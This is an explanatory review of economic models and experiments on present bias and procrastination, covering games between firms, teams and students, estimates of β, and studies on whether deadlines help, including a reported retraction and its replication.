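Huang and Zhou apply their method to two firms that must cooperate on a project. Each firm wants the other to take the smaller share of the revenue and pay the cost of starting. The cost rises or falls at random in each period. Each firm weights a payoff t periods away by 1/(1 + at), where a larger a means more impatience.

Suppose the shares are 6 and 4, and the starting cost moves up or down by a factor of 1.2 with equal probability. The patient firm has a = 0.1 and the impatient one a = 1, so the impatient firm values next period's payoff at half its amount. In one sharp equilibrium, the patient firm never gives in, and the impatient firm gives in as soon as the cost falls to about 3.6.

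Huang and Zhou show that the less impatient firm can always hold out successfully in this way, but the impatient firm sometimes can too. With these numbers, there is another sharp equilibrium in which the impatient firm never gives in and the patient firm gives in once the cost falls to about 2.5. The impatient firm is willing to wait for the cost to fall that far because the larger share is worth so much more than what it would get by giving in. Its refusal is sure to fail only if the firms differ extremely in patience. Here, Huang and Zhou's proof guarantees that it fails if the impatient firm's a is above 8 and the patient firm's a is close enough to zero.

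*Stackelberg stopping games* (2025) extends the idea of a game among selves to a leader who chooses a stopping plan before a follower responds. In one example, the leader's best plan at the start is to continue until the final date, but one period later it is better to stop immediately. If there is a final date, working backward from it again gives a plan that no later self will want to change.

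## Timing games in which players gain from acting together

Two procrastinators hurry in a race because whoever waits may lose the reward. Brocas and Carrillo also study a joint project, in which the same players each have a task that costs c, but neither receives v until one period after both have finished. Examples are two firms doing research together and two colleagues who each write half of a report.

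### A project that needs both players

Once one player has finished, the other faces the lone player's problem and acts with probability λ* per period. With β = 0.7, δ = 0.9, v = 10 and c = 4, that probability is 0.213. The next table compares the race with the joint project when neither player has acted yet.

| Value to today's self | Race | Joint project |
|---|---|---|
| Acting, if the other acts today | 2.30 | 2.30 |
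| Waiting, if the other acts today | 0 | 2.30 |
| Acting, if the other waits today | 2.30 | 0.14 |

A partner who acts today does not harm a player who waits, as a rival would, because the player can still finish later. A lone player who acts with probability λ* is indifferent between acting and waiting. Starting alone is much less attractive than in the race, because the player loses 4 immediately and then waits almost five periods on average for the partner to follow.

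Today's self therefore compares 0.14 with the value of leaving the project unstarted for another period. If later selves or the partner were likely to start soon, waiting would be worth more than 0.14 and today's self would wait. The two values are equal only if both players rarely start. While neither has acted, each acts with probability

γ = [(1 − δ) / (δ(1 − β))] × [βδ²v² / (c(2δv − c)) − 1].

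This γ is unrelated to the merit of a plaintiff's case. Its formula is the formula for λ* with βδv/c multiplied by δv/(2δv − c). That factor is below 1 whenever c is below δv, so γ is always smaller than λ*. At a cost of 4, γ is about 0.005, and on average 107 periods pass before either player starts. From the long-run view, the project is worth 0.22 to each player, compared with 3.65 for a lone player who acts at random and 5 for each player in the race.

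| Cost | Chance of acting per period, alone | In the race | In the joint project, before anyone starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.796 | 1 | 0.286 |
| 3 | 0.407 | 1 | 0.096 |
| 4 | 0.213 | 1 | 0.005 |
| 5 | 0.096 | 1 | 0 |

Both players acting today is also an equilibrium of the joint project, but a fragile one. A player who is certain that the partner will act today is indifferent between acting and waiting. A player who has the slightest doubt, and expects that both will otherwise act tomorrow, prefers to wait. Brocas and Carrillo count only stable equilibria, so they exclude this one but keep immediate action in the race.

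### When nobody ever starts

Nobody starts the joint project if the cost is at or above

c** = δv(1 − √(1 − β)),

which is 4.07 here. At a cost of 5, for example, starting would be worth 0.67 to today's self if the partner were sure to follow in the next period. But a partner left with a task that costs 5 acts with probability 0.096, and with that much delay starting is worth −2.08. The project never begins, although from the long-run view it would bring each player 4 if both acted now.

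The project fails because each player correctly believes that the other will procrastinate. Free-riding alone would not stop it. If both players were time-consistent, a partner left with the second task would do it immediately, so a player who expected nobody else to start would gain 3.1 by starting. The failure also depends on the partner acting at random once alone. If the partner were instead certain to follow one period later, starting would be worthwhile at any cost up to 5.67.

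For some values of β and δ, the cutoff c** lies below the whole range of costs at which a lone player delays. Nobody then starts at any cost in that range. This happens if

δ ≤ 1 / (1 + √(1 − β)).

With β = 0.7, the limit is 0.646, so the players must lose more than a third of a reward's value with each period of waiting. Brocas and Carrillo note that the condition can hold even when present bias is very weak. With δ = 0.9, it holds for any β between 0.988 and 1. But a lone player with so little bias delays only in a narrow range of costs, which at β = 0.99 runs from 8.17 to 8.91 for a reward of 10.

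According to Brocas and Carrillo, players have an even stronger tendency to rush into tempting tasks when their benefits rise as others act.

### A dull task in company

Players can also gain from acting together without sharing a project. In Cerrone's model, two people each have their own task, such as filing taxes, and find it less unpleasant if they do it in the same period, which cuts the cost by a fraction κ. The game has three periods, and anyone who has not acted before the third must act then. The cost rises over time, the later benefit is the same whenever a player acts, and δ is 1. Both players are sophisticates who know each other's β and correctly predict what the other will do.

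Cerrone limits κ so that doing the task later with a friend is never easier than doing it one period earlier alone. Without that limit, even someone with no present bias could sensibly wait for a friend.

Cerrone's example has two students who can take a compulsory maths test on any of three Tuesdays, at a cost of 2 on the first, 3.5 on the second or 10 on the third. Taking it together reduces the cost by 40 percent. Alice has β = 0.1 and Bob has β = 0.5. Alone, Bob would take the test on the second Tuesday. Alice's bias is so strong that she waits until the third Tuesday whatever Bob does. The table shows how this affects Bob.

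| Tuesday | Bob alone | Bob, if Alice waits for the third Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 now against ½ × 3.5 = 1.75, so waits | 2 now against ½ × 6 = 3, so acts |
| 2 | 3.5 now against ½ × 10 = 5, so acts | 3.5 now against ½ × 6 = 3, so would wait |

Bob knows that on the second Tuesday he would be tempted to wait another week and take the test with Alice, so he takes it on the first Tuesday, a week earlier than he would alone. Cerrone calls this the "avoidance of bad company". Alice's delay makes waiting riskier for Bob because he can no longer count on himself to take the test on the second Tuesday. In Brocas and Carrillo's slow race, by contrast, a rival's delay made it safer to wait.

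A less biased player may act later than a more biased one. Suppose acting costs 4, 5 and 7.5 in the three periods, acting together reduces the cost by 10 percent, and the partner has β = 0.4 and always waits until the third period. Alone, a player with β = 0.7 and a player with β = 0.77 would both act in the second period. With this partner, the player with β = 0.7 acts in the first period, but the player with β = 0.77 still acts in the second, because he can trust himself not to wait for the partner.

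This works only if Bob foresees his own weakness. If he is naive, he waits on the first Tuesday because he expects to take the test on the second, but a week later he decides to wait for Alice. The test then costs him 6 instead of the 3.5 it would have cost without her. Present bias is also necessary. If Bob's β were 1 and ordinary impatience made him prefer the second Tuesday, he would still prefer it when it arrived, so he would have no reason to act early without Alice. Finally, the cost must grow by a larger factor at the end than at the beginning, or there would be no players like Bob who delay once and then stop.

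### When company lengthens delay

If Alice's bias is a little weaker, the chance to act together can lead both players to act earlier. With β = 0.15, she would still wait until the third Tuesday if she were alone, since 0.15 × 10 = 1.5 is less than 2. But taking the test with Bob on the first Tuesday costs her only 1.2, so she joins him.

Two people who would each act immediately on their own can lead each other to delay. Suppose both have β = 0.7 and each expects the other to take the test on the second Tuesday. Acting alone today costs 2, while acting together next week costs 2.1, which each person discounts today to 1.47, so both wait. Cerrone finds the following pattern for her main case.

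| Pair | Possible effect of company |
|---|---|
| Two procrastinators, one worse than the other | None, or one or both act earlier |
| Two procrastinators of the same type | None, or both act earlier |
| Two people who would act at once alone | None, or both act later |
| One procrastinator and one person who would act at once | None, or one of them acts earlier or later |

When two players of the same type have several equilibria, Cerrone expects them to behave as they would alone, because that outcome is better for their current selves and safer for a player who is unsure what the other will do. The two players with β = 0.7 would therefore probably take the test on the first Tuesday after all, at a cost of 1.2 each. Having another player is more likely to change behavior when the two are of different types.

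A teacher who wanted less delay would therefore pair students like Alice with students like Bob. The students would not form these pairs on their own. A student like Alice would rather take the test with another Alice on the third Tuesday, at a cost of 6 each, than have Bob leave her to take it alone at a cost of 10. Cerrone advises the teacher to assign the pairs, or to match students at random if the teacher does not know their biases.

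That advice minimises delay, but not the unpleasantness of the test. With two Alices and two Bobs, total unpleasantness is 24 in mixed pairs and 16.2 if the students pair up with their own type (6 for each Alice and 2.1 for each Bob). Mixing lowers the unpleasantness for each Bob by only 0.1 and raises it for each Alice by 4. Cerrone acknowledges that her measure of efficiency leaves out the benefit of company, and that pairing students with their own type could be better if it were included.

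### A team with a deadline

In Gans and Landry's model, two players have two periods to complete a project of three identical tasks. Each can do at most one task per period, and either can do any of them. Both receive the reward when the team finishes, whoever did the work. There is no ordinary discounting. With β = 0.7, a reward of 10 and a cost of 4 per task, the last period can go in three ways:

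- If three tasks remain, the team cannot finish and nobody works.
- If two remain, both players work and each gains 6.
- If one remains, each works with probability 0.6, because each would rather leave it to the other, and each again expects to gain 6.

Working in the first period is therefore worth −4 + 0.7 × 6 = 0.2. Waiting is worth 4.2 if the partner works and nothing if the partner waits too. Each player therefore does the opposite of what they expect the partner to do. The best outcome is for exactly one of them to work in the first period.

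Two sophisticates who know everything about each other have no way to decide which of them should start, so Gans and Landry assume that identical players randomise. Each sophisticate works in the first period with probability 0.048, and the team finishes only 9 percent of the time. Two time-consistent players each work with probability 1/3 and finish 54 percent of the time. The gap depends heavily on the cost of each task. If each task costs 3, the sophisticates finish 61 percent of the time and the time-consistent players 79 percent.

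### How a naif revises her expectations

A naif initially believes that neither player has present bias. When she discovers her own, her action depends on which other beliefs she revises.

If she changes nothing else, she expects her partner to work with probability 1/3, as a time-consistent player would. Waiting is then worth 1.4, more than the 0.2 from working, so she waits. If she concludes only that her partner has noticed her bias, she expects him to foresee that she will wait and therefore to work, so she still waits. But if she concludes that he is biased too, and still thinks he doesn't know about her bias, she expects him to wait, so she works.

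The reasoning can continue through what he thinks she thinks, and so on. Gans and Landry (2022), in *I'm not sure what to think about them*, show that a naif works in the first period if she revises her beliefs about her partner's bias to a greater depth than her beliefs about what he knows of hers. If she revises all these beliefs without limit, she randomises like a sophisticate. Otherwise she waits. They also point out that, surprisingly, discovering her own bias can make a naif more willing to work. In the example here, her chance of working rises from 1/3 to 1.

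| Team | Who works in the first period | Chance of finishing |
|---|---|---|
| Two naifs who still think their partner is unbiased | Neither | 0 |
| Two naifs who each decide their partner is biased but unaware of their own bias | Both | 84 percent |
| One naif of each kind | One | 100 percent |
| A sophisticate and a naif of either kind | One | 100 percent |

A naive teammate helps because her mistaken beliefs lead her to a definite choice. A sophisticated or time-consistent partner who knows those beliefs can predict whether she will work, and work only if she won't. Replacing one member of a time-consistent team with a naif therefore raises the chance of finishing from 54 to 100 percent.

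Players who foresee only some of the bias can do worse than players who foresee none. A player who foresees their own bias but believes that their partner has none always waits in the first period, and two such players never finish. Two players who foresee each other's bias but are surprised by their own both work in the first period if they revise their remaining beliefs equally far and stop revising at some point.

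These results depend on the assumption that identical teammates cannot agree on who goes first. If they could, every team would complete exactly three tasks and naivete would have no value. Gans and Landry acknowledge this, but note that when a group needs one volunteer, often no one steps forward, as when each witness to a crime leaves it to someone else to call the police. The assumption is less plausible for two co-authors who can talk to each other. The odd number of tasks also matters, because with four tasks both players would have to work in both periods and neither could leave anything to the other.

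The model would also be hard to use for choosing a team, because the manager and a sophisticated partner would need to know how each naif will revise her beliefs after a discovery she does not expect to make.

Present bias can help a team more directly if each player's effort is useful without the other's. Haan and Hauck describe a model by Weinschenk in which players try to win a prize together, and their chance of winning rises with their total effort. Present-biased players work harder to get the prize quickly, which offsets the temptation to leave the work to others, and naifs do better than sophisticates.

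## What experiments and field data show about delay

The worked examples so far have mostly assumed that β is 0.7. Economists' estimates of β depend on what participants choose between. *A Meta-Analysis of Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting*, which combines 86 studies, puts β at 0.938 for money (95 percent confidence interval 0.905 to 0.972) and 0.750 for other rewards (0.643 to 0.857).

In the same analysis, present bias is stronger for effort than for money, but weaker than for consumption. For an unpleasant task, β therefore probably lies between 0.75 and 0.94, so 0.7 may be too low. With a cost of 4, a lone sophisticate who acts at random is predicted to wait 3.7 periods on average if β is 0.7, but only 1.3 if β is 0.8.

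An estimate of β also depends on the length of period an economist assumes. O'Donoghue and Rabin give the example of monthly data that reflect thirty daily decisions, each affected by a small bias. An economist who treats the month as a single period will estimate a very large bias, which will be a poor guide to how the same people choose between something now and something a month from now.

### Why choices over money measure the bias poorly

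Suppose an experimenter offers someone with β = 0.7 either $100 today or $102 in two weeks. If they have savings or a credit card, they can choose the $102 and still spend $100 today. They come out ahead as long as borrowing $100 for two weeks costs less than $2, so the choice depends on their interest rate and not on β. If present bias applied to the payments themselves, they would refuse to wait for less than about $143.

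O'Donoghue and Rabin conclude that choices between earlier and later payments reveal time preferences only if participants can't borrow or draw on savings, a condition they consider unlikely to hold in most experiments. They concede that many participants don't choose the option that makes them richest, and that nobody knows exactly what these people are doing. Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger directly compared choices about money with choices about unpleasant work in an experiment, and found present bias only for the work.

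People may also prefer money today because they doubt that a later payment will arrive, or because collecting it takes another trip. Some experimenters deal with this by delaying both payments, but then neither option is immediate, so present bias can't affect the choice. Even a short delay may remove the bias. *How Soon is Now?* estimates that β for money is between 0.902 and 0.924, but finds present bias only when participants receive the same-day payment immediately after the experiment.

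The gap in present bias between money and other rewards may be smaller than published estimates suggest. Imai, Rutter and Camerer (2021), in *Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation using Convex Time Budgets*, examine 220 estimates from 28 articles, all based on experiments in which participants divide a budget between an earlier and a later date. The type of reward explains more of the variation in estimates than any other factor, but its effect weakens once they correct for researchers' tendency to report stronger bias.

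### How much of the bias people foresee

There is less evidence about β̂, the bias that people expect in their future selves. To measure it, researchers need to observe people's predictions as well as their choices, and O'Donoghue and Rabin write that clean data of this kind have proved hard to find.

In an experiment by Augenblick and Rabin, participants chose how much of an unpleasant task to do immediately at various rates of pay. *Present-bias, procrastination and deadlines in a field experiment* (Bisin and Hyndman, 2020) reports that these participants foresaw only an estimated 10 to 24 percent of their present bias. If the true β is 0.7, that corresponds to a β̂ between about 0.93 and 0.97. Fedyk's participants had an estimated β̂ of 1.03 for themselves, which means they foresaw none of their present bias.

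Without a deadline, people this naive would put off many tasks indefinitely, including the one with a cost of 4 and a reward of 10. Sogo's nearly sophisticated employees, with a β̂ of 0.75, foresee 83 percent of their bias, far more than the participants in either experiment did.

### Whether naifs act later than sophisticates

O'Donoghue and Rabin's model predicts that a naif never does a costly task before a sophisticate with the same β. Cerrone and Lades (2017), in *Sophisticated and naïve procrastination*, tested this with students at Royal Holloway and found the opposite.

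The students had to put letters into envelopes on one of three consecutive Tuesdays. The task grew from 20 letters on the first Tuesday to 35 on the second and 60 on the third, so the time needed rose from about ten minutes to thirty. Everyone who did it received £8 one week after the third Tuesday, whichever date they had chosen. The students then made 24 choices about dividing money between two dates, and Cerrone and Lades used these choices to estimate each student's β.

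The researchers counted students with a β below 0.95 as present-biased. Before the task, they had asked all the students whether they delayed things that should be done promptly. Among the present-biased students, they classified those who answered yes as sophisticated and the rest as naive.

Of the 162 students who took part, 125 provided usable data. The next table shows when the 49 present-biased students did the task.

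| | 18 naifs | 31 sophisticates |
|---|---|---|
| First Tuesday | 72% | 39% |
| Second Tuesday | 11% | 26% |
| Third Tuesday | 17% | 26% |
| Never | 0% | 10% |
| Average estimated β | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Reported procrastinating in the past | 56% | 97% |

The difference in timing is statistically significant (p = 0.02), but the evidence is weaker without the students who never did the task (p = 0.08). Cerrone and Lades suggest that the sophisticates had developed a habit of procrastinating, which would make them more likely to delay again and would also explain why they knew about the problem.

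The theory's prediction applies to a naif and a sophisticate with the same β, but the sophisticates here had a stronger estimated bias. The workload also rose so steeply that the model predicts a difference only for very biased students. If the number of letters measures the effort, a naif and a sophisticate with a β above 0.57 both do the task on the first Tuesday, because 35 letters next week, even discounted by β, seem worse than 20 today. Only a β between about 0.33 and 0.57 makes the naif wait until the third Tuesday while the sophisticate acts on the first. At the average β in either group, both types should have acted at once, so the sophisticates' delay is more surprising than the naifs' promptness.

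It is also doubtful that the students classified as naifs were naive. With the Tuesdays numbered 1 to 3, they expected on average to do the task on date 1.39 and did it on date 1.44. Many may have been right to say they were not procrastinators. Cerrone and Lades estimated β from choices over money, and 52 of the 125 students were classified as future-biased, meaning that they gave extra weight to the later payment. If much of this variation is measurement error, some of the students labelled present-biased had no bias.

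### Impatient students and their uncashed cheques

In *Procrastination and Impatience*, Reuben, Sapienza and Zingales (2015) tested whether more impatient people also procrastinate more when delay is costly. They offered 284 MBA students at the University of Chicago a choice between an immediate cheque for money earned in an experiment and a larger cheque two weeks later. About 65 percent turned down an extra 2 percent for waiting, which corresponds to an annual interest rate of 67 percent. About 13 percent turned down even an extra 12 percent.

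Reuben and colleagues compared these choices with the students' timing on three tasks. Students who applied late to the MBA program gave up the chance of an early answer, which could have saved them from applying elsewhere. Those who put off a 20-minute online game missed prize draws. Students could leave the third task, a compulsory survey, until the last day without penalty.

Students who applied in the last of three rounds had two-week discount rates about 3.5 percentage points higher than those who applied in the first. Each week of delay in the game was associated with a discount rate 1.1 points higher, after adjusting for the amount of money at stake, gender, trust and a reasoning test. The relationship was not statistically significant for the survey. Reuben and colleagues take these results as support for the theory that impatience leads to procrastination when delay has a downside.

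The contrast between the game and the survey is less clear than this suggests. Before the adjustments, a difference of one standard deviation in delay went with a discount rate about half a point higher in both tasks, and neither result was significant. The result for late applications also weakened when the analysis included the 148 students who had made the cheque choice but never played the game.

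Of the 102 students who refused to wait two weeks for an extra 2 percent or more and received their cheque on the same day, 58 percent took more than two weeks to cash it, and 31 percent took more than four. Those who took more than two weeks could have had a larger cheque without getting the money any later.

Present bias can explain both why a student chooses a cheque today and why the student then delays cashing it. Getting the cheque today is appealing, but going to the bank takes immediate effort, which the student can put off until tomorrow. A student who planned to cash the cheque at once may have been naive about their own present bias. Students also cashed larger cheques sooner, as the theory predicts.

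Yet students who had shown no unusual impatience also left their cheques uncashed. Among those who had accepted an extra 1 percent or less for waiting and received the cheque two weeks later, half took more than another two weeks to cash it. A student's discount rate also did not directly predict how long they took. Reuben and colleagues argue that the effort of going to the bank hides the connection, because a patient student who happens to be going there today may also want the cheque now. They do find a connection when they replace each student's measured discount rate with one predicted from the three procrastination measures. But those measures predict slow cashing on their own, so this result may show only that people who delay one task tend to delay others.

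### Deadlines that people set for themselves

A sophisticate who expects to delay might welcome a deadline. *Procrastination, deadlines, and performance* (Ariely and Wertenbroch, 2002) was the best-known evidence on this for more than twenty years. In one experiment, 99 professionals on an executive course wrote three short papers, with either evenly spaced deadlines or deadlines they set themselves. In the other, 60 students proofread three documents over 21 days. A third had a deadline each week, a third set their own deadlines, and a third could submit everything on the last day.

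Ariely and Wertenbroch reported that many people set themselves deadlines and that this helped, but that evenly spaced deadlines imposed by someone else worked better. In their proofreading experiment, students with weekly deadlines supposedly made 136 corrections on average, compared with 71 for those with only a final deadline.

*Psychological Science* retracted Dan Ariely's procrastination study on September 2, 2026, according to Retraction Watch's *Procrastination study by Duke's Dan Ariely retracted* (2026). *Artificial Deadlines (Part 1)* (Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, 2026) had examined a data file for the study's proofreading experiment, sent from Ariely's email account to another researcher in 2006. Of the 20 students with only a final deadline, 18 had exactly the same number of corrections as another student on each of the three documents. Students who did well on one document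 were hardly more likely to do well on the next. The reported effect of deadlines was larger, relative to the variation between people, than the difference in height between men and women.

Simonsohn and colleagues concluded that someone had severely tampered with or fabricated the data. Wertenbroch, who said he had never had access to the data, found their evidence convincing and asked the journal to retract the article. In *An Update*, Ariely (2026) acknowledged "serious anomalies" and wrote that he could not explain them from his records or memory.

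Hyndman and Bisin (2025) repeated the proofreading experiment with 124 participants at an American university in *Replication of "Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance"*. They doubled the pay to 20 cents per correction and the penalty to $2 per day late. Around 90 percent of the participants who could set their own deadlines did so, on average about 12, 8 and 4 days before the end. But deadlines had a negligible effect on performance, whoever set them. Many participants dropped out, and even the group with imposed deadlines submitted only 52 percent of its documents. An earlier run with 120 participants had nearly the same results.

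The replication therefore found demand for deadlines but no benefit from them. *Field and Online Experiments on Procrastination and Willpower* (Burger, Charness and Lynham, 2010) also found that regular deadlines neither reduced procrastination on a long task nor increased completion. The task was to study for 75 hours in a monitored room over five weeks for $95. Hyndman and Bisin report that over 60 percent of students finished without weekly targets, but only about 40 percent finished with them.

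### How a deadline can backfire

Bisin and Hyndman's earlier field experiment helps explain why deadlines fail. Students at New York University had to alphabetize lists of 150 or 200 words, which usually took less than an hour per list. One group of 81 had a week to complete a single list for $20. Another 197 had two weeks to complete up to three lists for $15 each. A student who missed a deadline earned nothing for that list. The table shows the share of lists students completed.

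| | Could set their own deadlines | Had evenly spaced deadlines | Had only the final deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| One list | 57.1% | Not tested | 45.6% |
| Three lists | 36.8% | 40.6% | 47.0% |

The difference with a single list could easily be due to chance. With three lists, students who could set their own deadlines completed significantly fewer than those who had only the final deadline.

Students facing a deadline tended to start shortly before it, which left little time to correct mistakes. Those who started a few hours before a deadline had less than a 50 percent chance of finishing, compared with at least 70 percent for those who started a week or more ahead. Of those who gave up on the first list, 92 percent never attempted the second. Yet at the outset, students put their chance of finishing all three lists at 83 to 90 percent. Bisin and Hyndman therefore blame overconfidence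 about the task, as well as present bias, for the harm done by deadlines. In the models so far, by contrast, a player who decides to act always succeeds.

Bisin and Hyndman used survey answers to estimate each student's probability of setting a deadline, and classified students as present-biased if that probability was above one half. About 42 percent of the students fell into this group. They finished later than the others when they had one list to complete, but not when they had three.

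Bisin and Hyndman think that a repeated task prompts people to control themselves, for instance by setting mental deadlines. Another possible reason, from Brocas and Carrillo's model, is that finishing one task brings the next reward closer. But in that model a player can finish only one task per period, whereas these students could do several lists in a row. The test for present bias is also indirect. Complete naifs see no need for a deadline, so the test can't identify them by the deadlines they set.

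A sophisticate may not want to set a deadline. Heidhues and Strack show that someone with β-δ preferences never wants an earlier deadline if the payoff from acting is a fresh draw from the same distribution every day. In Hyndman and Bisin's *Procrastination, Self-Imposed Deadlines and Other Commitment Devices* (2021), a sophisticate may want one because the cost changes gradually, so a high cost today probably means a high cost tomorrow. But the sophisticate usually prefers either an immediate deadline or none. Neither model explains well why 31 percent of the students with a single list in the field experiment set a deadline that fell, on average, only 1.6 days before the end of the week.

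### What a rush before the deadline can reveal

Someone with no present bias may still finish a task at the last minute, though researchers sometimes treat people who do so as procrastinators. In Heidhues and Strack's example of a parking fine, such a person may wait because a better day to pay might still come. As the deadline approaches, fewer chances of a better day remain, so the person becomes more willing to pay.

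Completion dates can't separate the two explanations, as a small example shows. Two people each have two days to do an optional task with a reward of 10, and δ is 0.9. One has no present bias and the other is a sophisticate with β = 0.7. Each person's cost on each day is equally likely to be any of three values.

| | No present bias | β = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible costs | 2, 7 or 12 | 2, 5 or 12 |
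| Highest cost accepted on day 1 | 6.30 | 3.99 |
| Highest cost accepted on day 2 | 9.00 | 6.30 |
| Chance of acting on day 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Chance of acting on day 2, if still undone | 2/3 | 2/3 |

The person with present bias and the person without it both become twice as likely to act on the last day. An observer who sees only the dates on which they act can't tell them apart, but one who knew the costs could, because a person with no present bias who faced costs of 2, 5 or 12 would accept a cost of 5 on the first day.

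Heidhues and Strack prove that this problem is general. If the chance of finishing, among people who haven't yet finished, never falls as the deadline approaches, then for any β and δ some distribution of payoffs produces exactly that pattern, whether people are sophisticated or completely naive. Even unlimited data on completion dates therefore could not distinguish between these possibilities.

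Researchers can estimate present bias by assuming a shape for the payoff distribution, but the estimate may depend on that assumption. In one of Heidhues and Strack's examples, the person has no present bias (β = 1) and the payoffs follow a uniform distribution. An analyst who knows δ and the mean and variance of the payoffs, but assumes another common shape, estimates β to be between 0.561 and 0.819. Some of these wrong models fit so closely that the analyst would be unlikely to notice the mistake.

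Hyndman and Bisin reply that in their own model, present-biased people produce a distinct spike of completions at the deadline. That prediction also depends on assuming that costs drift in a particular way, so a spike is informative only if researchers have independent evidence of how costs behave.

Data would be more informative if they included what waiting is worth to the person. For example, a researcher could ask each day how much someone would pay to have their tax return filed immediately with no effort. As the remaining days run out, the value of waiting for a better day must fall quickly if the person has no present bias, but it falls more slowly if they do. Heidhues and Strack show how to calculate which values of β and δ fit such answers for a sophisticate. In their example, five days of answers reveal almost nothing, but twenty are enough to estimate β closely if the researcher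 already knows that δ is 1.

As O'Donoghue and Rabin recommend, researchers can also compare choices between now and later, which reflect both β and δ, with choices between two future dates, which reflect only δ.

### The missing test of a race

None of these experiments both measures people's present bias and puts them in a race. So they can't show whether a rival speeds up sophisticates, as Brocas and Carrillo predict, or whether an optimistic colleague can slow down a group of nearly sophisticated players, as Sogo predicts.

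The online game that Reuben and colleagues ran comes closest to a race. It was open for four weeks. At the end of each of the first three weeks, everyone who had already played was entered in a draw for a $500 iPhone, so a student who played in the first week was entered in three draws. Nearly half of the 284 students played in the first week, and 86 percent had played by the end of the second. By contrast, 40 percent left a compulsory survey until its last four days.

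The reward for playing early was small. If these students were the only players, about 138 of them shared the first draw, and a place in it was worth about $3.60. This suggests that even a slight advantage from finishing early may get people to act. But the game and the survey differed in many other ways, and the students did them more than a year apart. The draws were also not a race, because other players reduced a student's chance of winning but could not keep anyone who played in time out of the draw.

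Fedyk's accounting students competed for companies to analyse, yet on average they submitted their choices 15 days later than they had predicted. So mild competition did not eliminate delay. We can't tell whether competition reduced the delay, because there was no similar class without it. Fedyk also estimated β in a separate laboratory experiment with other participants.

A direct test could measure each person's β and β̂ using unpleasant tasks, then randomly assign people to do another task alone or against rivals. To test Sogo's prediction, researchers would also need to ask participants what they expect of each other, and tell some groups that one member has promised to finish tomorrow. Paying tied players in full in some groups and splitting the reward in others would show whether the rule for ties matters as much as the models imply.
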